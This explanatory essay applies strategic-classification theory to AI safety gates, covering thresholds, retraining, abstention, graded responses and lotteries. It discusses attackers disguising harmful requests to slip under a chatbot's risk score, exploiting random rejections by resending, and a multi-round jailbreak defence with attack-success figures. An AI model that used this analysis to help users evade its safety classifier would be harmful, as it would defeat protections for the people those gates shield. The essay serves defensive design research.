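As the threshold falls, more harmless requests join those gamed to score just below it, because the users sending them now have to game the score too. Once the threshold reaches 5, the most harmful requests start to drop out of this group because disguising them takes too much effort. At 3.5, the group is half harmless and half harmful. Refusing it would cause as many mistakes as it prevented, so retraining stops there, and half of all harmful requests still get through.

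A designer who looks ahead would lower the threshold further, to 2. She knows that when the threshold drops a little, the harmless users bunched at it will lower their scores to match, while some of the harmful ones will give up. Retraining the gate doesn't account for this, because the old data only show what users did under the old rule.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the designer's loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, curved like a bowl) and a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the data. Under similar conditions, the fixed point is also close to the optimum. Counting right and wrong verdicts, as in the example, doesn't give a smooth, strongly convex loss, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes adding a penalty term to the retraining step so that the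 fixed point matches the optimum.

Fixed points are also fragile. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) proved that fixed points disappear if a random fraction of users, however small, never games and the rest respond perfectly. In the example, when the threshold is 3.5, users who game send no requests that score between 3.5 and 8.5. Honest users who don't game still do, with natural scores up to 7. The company sees that it is refusing these harmless requests and raises the threshold to 7. Attackers then need much less disguise, requests pile up at 7, and the threshold starts falling again.

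Jagadeesan and colleagues also doubt that people respond so precisely. If they did, scores would pile up at the threshold and be missing just above it (or just below it, where a high score is good). American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Results of New York's high school exit exams did show it, but because teachers nudged pupils over the pass mark while grading, and it disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Unlike those teachers, who knew the cutoff and could control the score, chatbot users usually know neither the threshold nor their score.

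The researchers therefore suggest a model in which each user responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. This makes the best threshold less extreme and the social burden smaller. In their analysis, assuming that users respond perfectly gives the heaviest burden of a broad class of assumptions about behaviour. So the drop from 7 to 2 is better read as a worst case for users with a reach of 5 than as a forecast.

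### Who moves first

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on who adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best way around it, so the filter's designer moves first. If the designer retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers in effect move first, because their success depends on how the filter treats a message after it has been retrained in response.

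Moving first isn't always an advantage. In one of their examples, the designer predicts an outcome with linear regression and users can shift their features by up to a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 2 and the features' true effect has size 1. If the users move first instead of the designer, the designer's avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and the users' benefit rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Both sides do better because users who move first shift their features by only 1, since a bigger shift would make the designer give those features less weight.

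Attackers on an AI system probably wouldn't show such restraint. In the model, all users act as a single player, but one attacker among millions has almost no effect on the next version of the gate. He has no reason to hold back unless he can coordinate with others or wants to keep a jailbreak working by using it sparingly. He can also try a new wording within seconds, much faster than a company can retrain a classifier. So for most requests, it seems right to assume that the designer leads.

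Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found that adapting quickly can backfire. They modelled populations of banks and borrowers in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. Good borrowers can apply as they are or pay to look better, while bad borrowers can fake their application at a low cost or improve at a higher one. Moderate banks can't detect faking. Strict banks reject fakers, but they also reject good borrowers who haven't paid to look better.

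When half of the borrowers were good, every starting point the researchers tried led to the same result. All banks became strict, good borrowers paid to look better, and bad borrowers kept faking even though it no longer worked. The social burden appeared again, this time without any bank planning it.

A second outcome is possible if the share of good borrowers is above λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the bank's loss on a bad loan and ρ its gain on a good one. All banks are then moderate, good borrowers pay nothing, and bad borrowers fake and get loans. With λ = 50 and ρ = 10, this requires more than 83% good borrowers. Most people who use a chatbot are honest, but that may not be enough to justify a lenient gate. If one harmful answer does a thousand times as much damage as an answer to an honest request does good, more than 99.9% of requests would have to be honest.

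To test the effect of adaptation speed, the researchers set ρ to 20 and the share of good borrowers to 85%. When banks and borrowers adapted equally fast, 30% of starting points led to the lenient outcome, which banks like least. That share rose to 52% when banks adapted five times as fast, probably because faster banks become moderate to attract good borrowers before those borrowers start paying for a better application.

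Couto and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Zrnic and colleagues' because they model many institutions instead of one. Another likely reason is that the borrowers in Couto and colleagues' model copy whatever works now, while the users in Zrnic and colleagues' model learn to anticipate retraining.

Better detection helped much more than speed. When moderate banks could recognise faking, 96% of starting points ended with banks being moderate, good borrowers paying nothing extra and bad borrowers improving. An estimator that is harder to fool would therefore help honest users as well as the company.

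### How well the theory fits language models

The designer in Hardt and colleagues' game knows the cost, c, of every change. Nobody has an agreed way to measure this for text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, counts the tokens and time an attack uses, but not the skill needed to devise it. c can also drop suddenly, because someone may spend weeks finding a jailbreak that others can then copy with almost no effort. Without knowing c, a designer can't work out the reach or how far to move the threshold. Researchers have measured c in some cases, and a later section covers what they found.

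The theory also assumes that a user gets the full benefit as soon as the classifier accepts them. An attacker on a language model wants particular content, and disguising the request can spoil it, which helps the designer. Suppose that each point of disguise destroys a fifth of the answer's value to the attacker with v = 10. Each point then reduces his net gain by 2 in addition to the original 0.2, so his reach shrinks from 50 to about 4.5. A threshold of about 2.5 would now stop him, whereas no threshold could before.

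The usefulness an attacker loses by disguising a request will vary a lot. Translating the request, for example, may lose him nothing, since he can translate the answer back. A gate has the problem the theory describes if the disguises that fool it take away little of the answer's usefulness, but the problem is much milder if attackers have to ask for something less useful.

The theory also assumes that everyone wants the same verdict. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends it to users who want a correct prediction, such as people who adjust their profile to get better recommendations. These users' changes can make the system more accurate. Adversarial users, at the other extreme, want the prediction to be wrong.

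A programmer who explains to an AI gate that he maintains the library wants it to judge him correctly, while an attacker who gives the same explanation wants it to make a mistake. The theory treats both as spending effort to lower a score, but a strict threshold does less damage if the true explanation takes less effort to give than the false one. Suppose honest users spend 0.05 units of effort per point instead of 0.2, perhaps because they can attach their project files. The threshold still has to be 2 to stop attackers with v = 1, but an honest user with a score of 4 now spends 0.1 instead of 0.4 to reach it.

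Honest people may not make even this small effort. Brückner and Scheffer found that when changing emails was easiest in one of their models, the average spam message gained about 15 words and lost 18, while the average legitimate message gained and lost fewer than two. They explain that legitimate senders and recipients want the same thing, and that most real senders don't write with spam filters in mind. Not adapting does little harm when the filter lets nearly all legitimate mail through, but a gate that has lowered its threshold from 7 to 2 would refuse many honest users who write as they always have.

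### A game with more than one message

In Hardt and colleagues' model, users get one attempt, but a chatbot user can read the reply and try again. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a game played over several rounds. In each round, the defender can accept a prompt, reject it, or redirect the user by declining and offering something safer. The attacker sees the response before choosing the next prompt. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0.

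Redirecting avoids an immediate failure but keeps the conversation going. The attacker can build the next prompt on the safer reply and may succeed a round or two later. A defender who considers only the current message could choose a response that looks safe but makes a later jailbreak easier.

Han and Zhu distinguish three situations. In the worst, the prompt has already succeeded. In what they call fragile safety, the defender has blocked the prompt, but many similar ones would work. In a local equilibrium, the prompt fails and so do nearly all similar ones, so the attacker gains little by trying variations. Testing a single wording can't distinguish the last two. Uppaal and colleagues found that the safety of an answer depended on the wording for a quarter of dual-use requests, which suggests that fragile safety is common.

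Their defence simulates the attacker, with the aim of reaching a local equilibrium. After a prompt that seems safe, it tests possible follow-ups, records those that would cause a jailbreak, and from then on blocks anything very close to them in meaning. The researchers tested it with an automated attacker that focused on promising lines of attack and had 100 attempts per run.

| Model | Average jailbreaks without the defence | Average jailbreaks with the defence |
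| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence helped on every model, but an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded many times. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer would get it with either 18 successes or 46.

The game also leaves out honest users. The defender loses nothing by rejecting a harmless request, so rejecting every prompt would give the defender the best possible result. Han and Zhu argue that their defence is precise because it blocked few prompts, but those prompts all came from a simulated attacker. The payoffs also can't justify redirecting a prompt instead of rejecting it, because the main advantage of redirecting is that an honest user still gets some help.

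## Does declining to decide on uncertain cases reduce gaming?

A designer who doesn't trust a borderline score can decline to decide, which researchers call abstention. For example, an intrusion detection system can hand an ambiguous alert to an analyst instead of clearing or blocking the traffic itself. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) added this option to strategic classification, as far as they know for the first time. They found that abstention can lower the designer's loss and stop unqualified users from gaming. In their main example, though, it does this by raising the score that users need, which a designer can also do without abstaining.

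### The game with a third option

In this model, users want a high score, as loan applicants do, whereas they would want a low risk score. A qualified user is one who should be approved, which for an AI gate would be someone with a harmless request. The letter c, which earlier stood for a user's loss from changing a score, now stands for the designer's loss from an abstention.

The designer moves first and publishes two rules. The classifier f(z) is 1 if a score of z earns a yes and 0 if it earns a no. The second rule, d(z), is 1 if the designer acts on that verdict and 0 if she abstains. A user with natural score x then chooses the score z that maximises

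f(z) × d(z) − γ × distance(x, z).

The user gains 1 from a yes and nothing from a no or an abstention. The number γ sets how much the user loses by moving, and moving never changes whether the user is qualified.

The designer wants to minimise the average of

l × d(z) + c × (1 − d(z)).

Here l is the loss from a decision. It is 0 for a correct decision and, in the example below, 1 for a mistake. The abstention cost c is between 0 and 1 and covers things like an analyst's time.

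Optimal abstention never raises the designer's loss, because never abstaining is still one of her options. This holds for any classifier, population and c. But the gain may be small, and the result assumes that the designer can work out how users will respond. If she guesses which cases to abstain on, she can do worse than if she had decided them all.

Gaming also doesn't call for less abstention. When nobody games, the designer abstains wherever her chance of a mistake is greater than c. If she learns that users game and starts to say yes in some of those cases, she is making decisions that were already too unreliable to be worthwhile, and more unqualified users can get a yes by gaming. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that this can't be optimal as long as the classifier favours users who are more likely to be qualified. The proof only rules out abstaining on only some of the original cases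 and no others, so the best rule might still drop some cases and add new ones.

They also prove that the designer can treat scores that receive a no as if nobody had gamed them, since no user games a score to get a no. Abstaining affects how users behave only when it replaces a yes.

### An example with numbers

In the paper's main example, natural scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Users with natural scores above 0 are qualified and those below 0 are not, and the classifier accepts scores of 0 or higher. The designer abstains on any score less than T away from 0, so a user needs a score of at least T to be accepted.

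The cost of moving is γ times the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples it. The furthest a user will move to get a yes is K = 1/√γ, which plays the same role as reach.

When K = 1 and c = 0.3, unqualified users with scores between −1 and 0 raise them to 0 and get a yes if there is no abstention. These users are a quarter of the total and each yes is a mistake, so the loss is 0.25. They raise their scores by half a point on average, which is 0.125 points averaged over all users.

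The best band has T = 1. Unqualified users would have to move by more than a point, so none of them games the score. The designer abstains on those between −1 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

With K = 3, abstention reduces the loss but increases gaming by unqualified users. Without abstention, every unqualified user can reach 0, so the loss and the average gaming are both 0.5. The best band extends to T = 2, the top of the scale. Users between −1 and 0 can still reach T, which contributes 0.25 to the loss, and abstaining on everyone below −1 adds 0.075. The total loss is 0.325, but gaming by unqualified users rises to 0.625 because, although half as many of them game, those who do move 2.5 points on average instead of 1. If c is below 0.5, abstention increases gaming by unqualified users whenever K is between about 2.83 and 4.

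Above K = 4, every user can reach every score, and the loss is 0.5 whatever the designer does. A band only makes unqualified users move further. They are like the attacker in the earlier example who valued an answer so highly that no threshold could stop him.

### Qualified users have to game instead

These gaming figures cover only unqualified users. Alkarmi and colleagues note that abstention can give qualified users a reason to game, but they leave them out because a qualified user who games doesn't add to the designer's loss.

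It does take the user some effort. With K = 1, a qualified user with a natural score of 0.4 used to get a yes without doing anything. Her score now falls inside the band, so she has to raise it by 0.6. The paper doesn't add up this effort, but its formulas imply an average of 0.125 over all users, exactly the amount of gaming that unqualified users gave up. Total gaming is therefore unchanged, but qualified users now do all of it.

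With K = 3, gaming by qualified users rises from 0 to 0.5, so total gaming more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.125.

This is the social burden again. As with a tightened threshold, it assumes that honest users are willing and able to game. If they aren't, the designer abstains on them too. In the case with K = 1, her loss would double to 0.15, and a quarter of all users would deserve a yes but not get one.

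### Abstaining or moving the threshold

The paper also keeps the classifier's threshold at 0, which is the right place only if nobody games. A designer who can move the threshold does better by setting it at 1 and never abstaining. Qualified users with scores between 0 and 1 then raise them to 1, no unqualified user finds it worthwhile to do the same, and the loss is zero instead of 0.075. Alkarmi and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their assumptions.

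The band and the moved threshold have the same effect on behaviour because users gain nothing from either a no or an abstention. They respond only to the lowest score that gets a yes, which is 1 in both cases. The two designs differ only in how they treat people who stay below that score. Here those people are all unqualified, so refusing them adds no loss, while abstaining on those between −1 and 0 adds a loss of 0.3 each. A one-sided band from 0 to 1 would also reduce the loss to zero without moving the classifier's threshold.

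When c is above 0.5, abstaining adds more loss than a coin toss. For K = 1, the best band then has T = 0.5. Everyone whose natural score is inside the band can reach 0.5 and does, so the designer never abstains. The band acts only as a higher threshold, but it still cuts her loss from 0.25 to 0.125, however large c is.

The table compares the options for c = 0.3. The last column and the rows for qualified users are calculated from the paper's assumptions.

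| | No abstention, threshold 0 | Best band around 0 | No abstention, best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K = 1: designer's loss | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0 |
| K = 1: gaming by unqualified users | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| K = 1: gaming by qualified users | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| K = 3: designer's loss | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| K = 3: gaming by unqualified users | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| K = 3: gaming by qualified users | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

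With K = 3, the threshold would have to be 3 to keep out every unqualified user, but scores stop at 2. Braverman and Garg (2020) point out in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that a higher threshold can't restore accuracy if users can reach the top of the scale. Moving the threshold still does better than the band, but half of the unqualified users get through under both rules.

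### When the score doesn't settle who is qualified

In the settings discussed so far, the natural score can be used to tell exactly who is qualified. This is far from true for an AI gate, which may receive the same words from a programmer and an attacker. When the labels are noisy, abstention is useful in its own right.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes Chow's 1970 rule for when to abstain if nobody games. A designer should abstain when the probability that a user is qualified lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining. If c is 0.3, she should abstain between 30% and 70%. In the noiseless example, the probability is always 0% or 100%, so gaming is the only possible reason to abstain. With noise, some cases are close to even. Either verdict on an even case has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for abstaining.

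Alkarmi and colleagues simulated noisy labels by adding a random amount, typically about half a point, to each natural score before deciding who counted as qualified. A user with a natural score of 0.2 is then qualified about 66% of the time. Applying this noise to the case with K = 1 and c = 0.3 gives the following losses:

- 0.252 with the threshold at 0 and no abstention
- 0.125 with the best band around 0
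- 0.100 with the threshold moved to 1 and no abstention
- 0.087 with both a higher threshold and abstention

The moved threshold still does better than the band around 0, but combining the two is now best. The designer says yes from 1.26 upwards, says no below −0.26, and abstains in between. Everyone with a natural score above 0.26 games their score to reach 1.26. That leaves her abstaining on users with natural scores between −0.26 and 0.26, the same users she would abstain on if nobody gamed.

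Abstention also reduces the loss by the same amount as it would without gaming, from 0.100 to 0.087. So in this example, raising the threshold offsets the gaming, while abstention reduces the loss from uncertain cases. These roles would be less distinct if users differed in how far they were willing to move their scores, or if the scale ended before the threshold could rise by the full amount.

The paper's simulations keep the classifier at 0, so they can't separate these two effects. In them, the best band was consistently wider with gaming than without it. Abstention did little to reduce the harm from gaming when gaming took almost no effort, but helped a great deal once it took real effort. The benefit then faded as gaming became too difficult for most users anyway. It also shrank as noise increased, because strategic and honest users became harder to tell apart.

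### A limit from image recognition

Research on image classifiers suggests that an option to reject inputs adds limited protection, even when the designer can choose everything else. Attackers change a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, a reject option at most doubles the size of the changes a classifier can withstand.

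Suppose a genuine cat picture sits at 0 on a line and a genuine dog picture at 6. A classifier that has to label every picture can split the line at 3, so it withstands any change smaller than 3. A classifier that can decline to label anything between the two pictures withstands any change smaller than 6, because an attacker has to move one picture all the way to the other's position to get the wrong label.

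Tramèr used the result to check published claims about 14 defences designed to detect altered pictures. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers knew how to build. Later tests had broken many such defences completely.

The result doesn't transfer exactly to a gate. Tramèr's attackers can push a picture towards any wrong label, while users of a gate all push their scores in the same direction, which is why moving the threshold works so well in the examples above. The result is still a reason to be sceptical if a company reports that a filter became many times harder to fool just because it could decline to decide.

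### What happens after an abstention

When an AI system declines to decide on a request, the abstention is just a refusal if the user gets no answer and nobody reviews the request later. Abstaining on an honest user's request then hurts that user as much as mistakenly refusing it would, so the designer has no good reason to count it as 0.3 of a mistake instead of a whole one.

A review would make the difference real. In the noiseless case with K = 1, suppose that an accurate reviewer checks everyone who scores between 0 and 1. Qualified users in that range can leave their scores alone and wait for the reviewer to clear them. Unqualified users gain nothing by moving into the range, and raising their scores to 1 is still not worth it. Nobody games, and the designer loses 0.3 on each of a quarter of her users, or 0.075 overall. Her loss is the same as with the paper's band, but qualified users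 bear no burden except any wait.

Review can also make gaming riskier. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a designer who checks some claims and penalises the false ones. In their example, a loan applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating their assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught leaves them 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender catches 5% of false claims, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. Because checks sometimes accuse honest people, the researchers find that people are best off with just enough checking to deter gaming.

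A fallback is quicker than a review because a weaker model answers immediately. Anthropic offers both a fallback and something close to a bare abstention on Claude Fable 5. By default, an Opus model answers a flagged request. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit and resend the message or send it to a less capable model.

Alkarmi and colleagues' model fits the pause better than the fallback. In it, every user in the band gets nothing, and the designer loses the same amount, c, for each. With a fallback, the designer's loss depends on who is asking. An honest user loses only the difference between the stronger and weaker AI models' answers, while an attacker still gets whatever harmful help the weaker one provides.

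A fallback can also give users a reason to game the score. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies users who move up and down a ladder of levels, each with a higher reward than the last. A yes moves the user up, a no moves them down, and an abstention leaves them where they are. When keeping a level is valuable enough, stronger users try to move up while weaker ones do just enough to stay put. The paper's main results exclude this case, but it is the one that resembles a fallback. An attacker whose request would otherwise be refused might disguise it just enough to get the weaker model's answer, which he would have no reason to do if a mid-range score got him nothing.

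## When does a graded response beat outright refusal?

If nobody games the risk score, and an answer's good and harm are both proportional to access, a graded response never beats a binary gate, which either answers in full or refuses. Suppose a full answer to a request with a score of 5 does 6 units of good and 4 units of harm on average. Half access does half of each, for a net gain of 1, while full access gains 2. If the harm were 8 units, half access would lose 1, full access would lose 2 and refusal would lose nothing. The best choice at any score is therefore full access or refusal, except where good and harm are equal and the level of access makes no difference.

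So there needs to be a reason to grade the response. One can be gaming, because the rule that maps risk scores to access affects which scores users send. Another can be that harm doesn't rise in proportion to access.

### A ramp instead of a threshold

In the worked example, full access is worth v = 1, each point of reduction costs c = 0.2, and requests with natural scores above 7 are harmful. The reach is 5 points, so a binary gate needs a threshold of 2 to stop the attackers. Suppose the designer replaces it with a ramp, a gate on which access falls steadily instead of all at once. Access is 1 up to a score of 2 and 0 from 7 upwards, and in between it is

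a(s) = (7 − s) / 5.

Under the binary gate, a user whose request has a natural score of 6 can get full access by lowering her score four points at a cost of 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2. On the ramp, she gets 0.2 of access without doing anything. Lowering her score by a point would add another 0.2 of access but would also cost 0.2.

| Natural score | Binary gate: access without gaming | Binary gate: access with gaming | Binary gate: net gain with gaming | Ramp: access, and net gain, without gaming |
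| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical. The ramp gives each user from the start what they would have had left after gaming the binary gate.

This ramp is shallow enough that users gain nothing by gaming it. Lowering a score by one point gains a user v times the slope and costs c, so gaming isn't worthwhile as long as the slope is at most c/v. This means access must fall from 1 to 0 over a range of scores at least as wide as the user's reach. Here the slope is exactly c/v, so users are indifferent between gaming the score and leaving it alone. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent user leaves the input alone, and a designer who doesn't want to rely on this can make the ramp slightly shallower.

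If some points are harder to remove than others, the condition must hold for every pair of scores, so the difference in access multiplied by v must not exceed the cost of moving between them. This limits graded responses where a ready-made jailbreak can disguise any request completely. If using one costs 0.3 in total and v is 1, a gate can vary access by at most 0.3 over the whole scale without being gamed.

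Real gates have only a handful of levels, so access falls in steps. Suppose access is 1 up to a score of 2, 0.5 up to 4.5, and 0 above that. A user at 4 will still put in 0.4 of effort to lower her score to 2, because that adds 0.5 to her access. A user at 6 can get half access for 0.3 of effort or full access for 0.8, and nets 0.2 either way. Each step acts as a small threshold that users just above it have a reason to game.

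### When the ramp does better

If every request between 2 and 7 is harmless and everyone games, users are equally well off under both gates. The binary gate gives all harmless requests full access, compared with an average of 0.64 on the ramp, but for honest users the effort of gaming offsets the difference. A designer who counts that effort in full should be indifferent between the gates, while one who cares only about how much help people get should prefer the binary gate.

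The comparison changes when scores are noisy, because some requests scored between 2 and 7 then come from attackers. The table covers 100 requests with a natural score of 6 and counts each unit of access as +1 for an honest user and −1 for an attacker.

| Who sends the 100 requests, and who games | Binary gate | Ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 honest users and 40 attackers, everyone games, effort ignored | 20 | 4 |
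| The same, minus honest users' effort | −28 | 4 |
| 30 honest users and 70 attackers, everyone games, effort ignored | −40 | −8 |
| 60 honest users and 40 attackers, only attackers game | −40 | 4 |

When the designer ignores effort, the ramp does better only if access at these scores does net harm, as in the third row, because it gives everyone less access. When she counts honest users' effort in full, the ramp does better whenever any attackers have that score. Its advantage is the effort that gaming takes multiplied by the number of attackers, which is 0.8 × 40 = 32 in the second row.

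The last row matters most for an AI gate. If honest users don't game, the binary gate refuses all 60 of them and gives the 40 attackers full access, which is nearly the opposite of what a safeguard should do. The ramp gives both groups 0.2 access. Over all harmless requests, spread evenly from 0 to 7, honest users who never game get average access of 0.29 under the binary gate and 0.64 on the ramp. Brückner and Scheffer's work on spam, in which legitimate senders hardly changed their emails, suggests that it is realistic to assume honest users don't game.

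A ramp can also help if attackers value answers somewhat more than honest users do. With v = 1.4 for attackers, the binary gate has to lower its threshold to 0. Honest users with v = 1 then net 0.36 on average if they all game the score whenever they gain by it, and almost nothing if none of them do. A ramp that falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 7 is just shallow enough to deter the attackers, and it gives honest users 0.5 on average with no effort.

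### When it fails

The ramp does not protect against the attacker with v = 10. Each point he takes off his score brings 0.2 of access, worth 2 to him, and costs only 0.2. He therefore lowers his score to 2 and gets full access, as he would under the binary gate.

To deter him, the designer would have to limit the slope to c/v = 0.02 per point, so access could vary by only 0.2 over the 10-point scale. She could set access at 1 for a birthday poem and 0.8 for a request for attack code, or at 0.2 for the poem and 0 for the attack code. Neither policy is much use as a safeguard, and no other shape avoids the problem, because his reach of 50 points is five times the length of the scale.

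The slope condition also depends on each point taking the same effort to remove. For text, the first few points probably take much less effort than later ones. Suppose the effort grows with the square of the distance, as in the abstention example, so that lowering a score by d points takes 0.04 × d² units of effort. The reach is still 5, but the first point takes only 0.04 units, and the first tenth of a point takes 0.0004.

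Any ramp, however shallow, then attracts some gaming. On the ramp from 2 to 7, a user gains most by lowering her score by 2.5 points, because the 0.5 she gains in access exceeds the 0.25 she loses by gaming the score. The user at 6 ends up with access of 0.7 instead of 0.2. Attackers with natural scores up to 8.25 now also benefit from lowering their scores enough to get onto the ramp. A ramp half as steep would halve the typical shift to 1.25 points but wouldn't eliminate it.

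The designer can shut out the harmful requests again by moving the whole ramp down by 1.25 points. But honest users who don't game the score then get less than before, so the ramp loses part of its main advantage.

### The conditions behind the ramp

Braverman and Garg proved a general version of this result. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort qualified users spend on gaming. They assume that each user has a single score, that looking less qualified takes no effort, and that changing the score directly never takes more effort than changing it in two stages. The designer also has to publish the rule and stick to it. Under these conditions, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game.

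The proof starts with any rule and replaces it with one that gives each user what they would gain by gaming the original, minus the cost of gaming it. Applied to the threshold at 2, this replacement produces the ramp from 2 to 7. The proof assumes that moving in two stages never costs less than moving directly. A squared cost violates this assumption, because two short moves have a lower total cost than one long move.

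The result also fails if honest users' effort counts for less than their access. For example, if each unit of effort has a weight of 0.5, the ramp beats the threshold at a given score only when fewer than two-thirds of the requests at that score are honest. If the weight is 0, the cutoff is one half.

When only accuracy matters, the best rule can be quite different. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a regulator that tests products, such as cars for their emissions, when the maker can falsify the test's inputs. If falsifying is expensive enough, a strict threshold passes every compliant product and no others, although some compliant makers have to falsify to reach it. In the worked example, the threshold of 2 does this.

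*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) solves the case in which each point of score manipulation takes the same effort. Applied to the AI gate, its solution implies that a threshold works perfectly as long as users' reach is no longer than the distance from the lowest harmful score to the bottom of the scale, which is 7 points here. If their reach is longer, the best rule is a ramp with a slope of c/v.

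If c falls to 0.1, the reach is 10 and the designer would need a threshold of −3. Even with a threshold of 0, every attacker scoring below 10 gets full access. On a ramp where access falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 10, attackers who don't game their scores get between 0 and 0.3, or 0.15 on average. Honest users can lower their scores to 0 and get full access.

On this ramp, though, both groups are indifferent between gaming and not gaming, and in the solution the honest users game while the attackers don't. The designer could break the tie by giving slightly more access at the attackers' scores and slightly less at the honest users' scores. But she would still depend on honest people to do all the gaming, which is the reverse of what an AI company should expect. If nobody games, honest users get 0.65 on average, still much more than they would get with a threshold of 0.

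Commitment may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Braverman and Garg also proved that if a randomised rule is more accurate than the best threshold, the designer could always do better by abandoning that rule after users have responded. An AI company could do this by accident. Once the ramp removes the reason to game, the company's logs contain scores that users haven't gamed, and the requests between 2 and 7 look mostly harmless. Retraining for accuracy on those logs would replace the ramp with a threshold at 7, and attackers would start gaming again.

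### Lotteries and noise

The rules in these papers accept each user with some probability rather than giving partial answers, so access of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance of full approval. In an example from Braverman and Garg, half the users are unqualified and have a score of 1, and half are qualified and have a score of 2. A user who moves from 1 to 2 gives up the equivalent of half the value of acceptance. Every deterministic rule ends up treating the two groups alike and is right half the time. A rule that always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 with probability 0.5 gives nobody a reason to move and is right 75% of the time.

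A lottery is equivalent to partial access only under fairly strict conditions:

- Users must value a one-in-five chance of the whole answer as much as a certain fifth of it.
- The expected harm must also be the same in both cases.
- Users must choose their disguise before the draw and get only one draw.

Chatbots usually fail the last condition. If an attacker can resend a request freely, and each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of a full answer, he has an 89% chance of getting one within ten attempts without lowering his risk score. A partial answer doesn't have this weakness, at least if resending the request returns the same partial answer. The designer could make one random draw per user and subject, but the gate would then have to recognise a reworded request as the same one, and a user could get a new draw by opening a new account.

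The second condition also matters because a fifth of a working exploit may be useless to an attacker, while giving one person in five the complete exploit can lead to real damage.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the case for randomising to inputs with any number of features. The best randomised rule is never worse than the best deterministic one, because a designer can always put all the probability on a single classifier. They prove that it is strictly better if the best deterministic classifiers still make mistakes and two of them are equally good but no single disguise fools both. An attacker then has to guess which one will be used.

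The proof assumes that the users' best response is the worst one for the designer. That is true of attackers, but an honest user who games a filter that would have wrongly refused her is correcting its mistake. So the result seems most reliable for filters that rarely refuse honest users. It also relies on a new random draw for each decision, which is a problem if users can keep trying.

Noise in the score can have the same effect as a lottery. If the gate has a fixed threshold but the estimator adds random error to each score, the chance of a full answer falls gradually as the natural score rises. Braverman and Garg suggest this as a way around the commitment problem, since limiting what a designer can see is easier than making her ignore it. They also show that enough noise can make the best threshold equally accurate for two groups that differ only in how easily they game the score.

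By their formula for bell-shaped noise, nobody in the worked example would game the score if the error had a standard deviation of at least 2 points. With the threshold at 4.5, a harmful request with a natural score of 8 would then get a full answer about 4% of the time. This would be tolerable if users had only one attempt. But if each rewording produces a new error, attackers can exploit the noise by trying several phrasings, just as they already exploit estimator error.

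### Does a partial answer do only partial harm?

So far, we have assumed that halving access also halves the harm. If a partial answer keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the harm, it can beat both a full answer and a refusal, even when nobody games the risk score. Suppose that half of the people who send "find vulnerabilities in my code" are attackers, and that a full answer does 1 unit of harm when it goes to an attacker and 1 unit of good otherwise. Full answers and refusals both average 0. If a list of flaws and fixes keeps 0.9 of the benefit and 0.2 of the harm, it averages 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. But if the list itself is the dangerous part, it might keep 0.5 of the benefit and 0.8 of the harm. It then averages −0.15, and refusing is better.

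OpenAI's training of GPT-5 is the largest published test of partial answers. Yuan and colleagues calculated the reward for each answer by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 0.1, while a general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 0.9 scores 0.54. When a safe partial answer exists, this reward pushes the model towards it and away from both refusals and dangerous answers.

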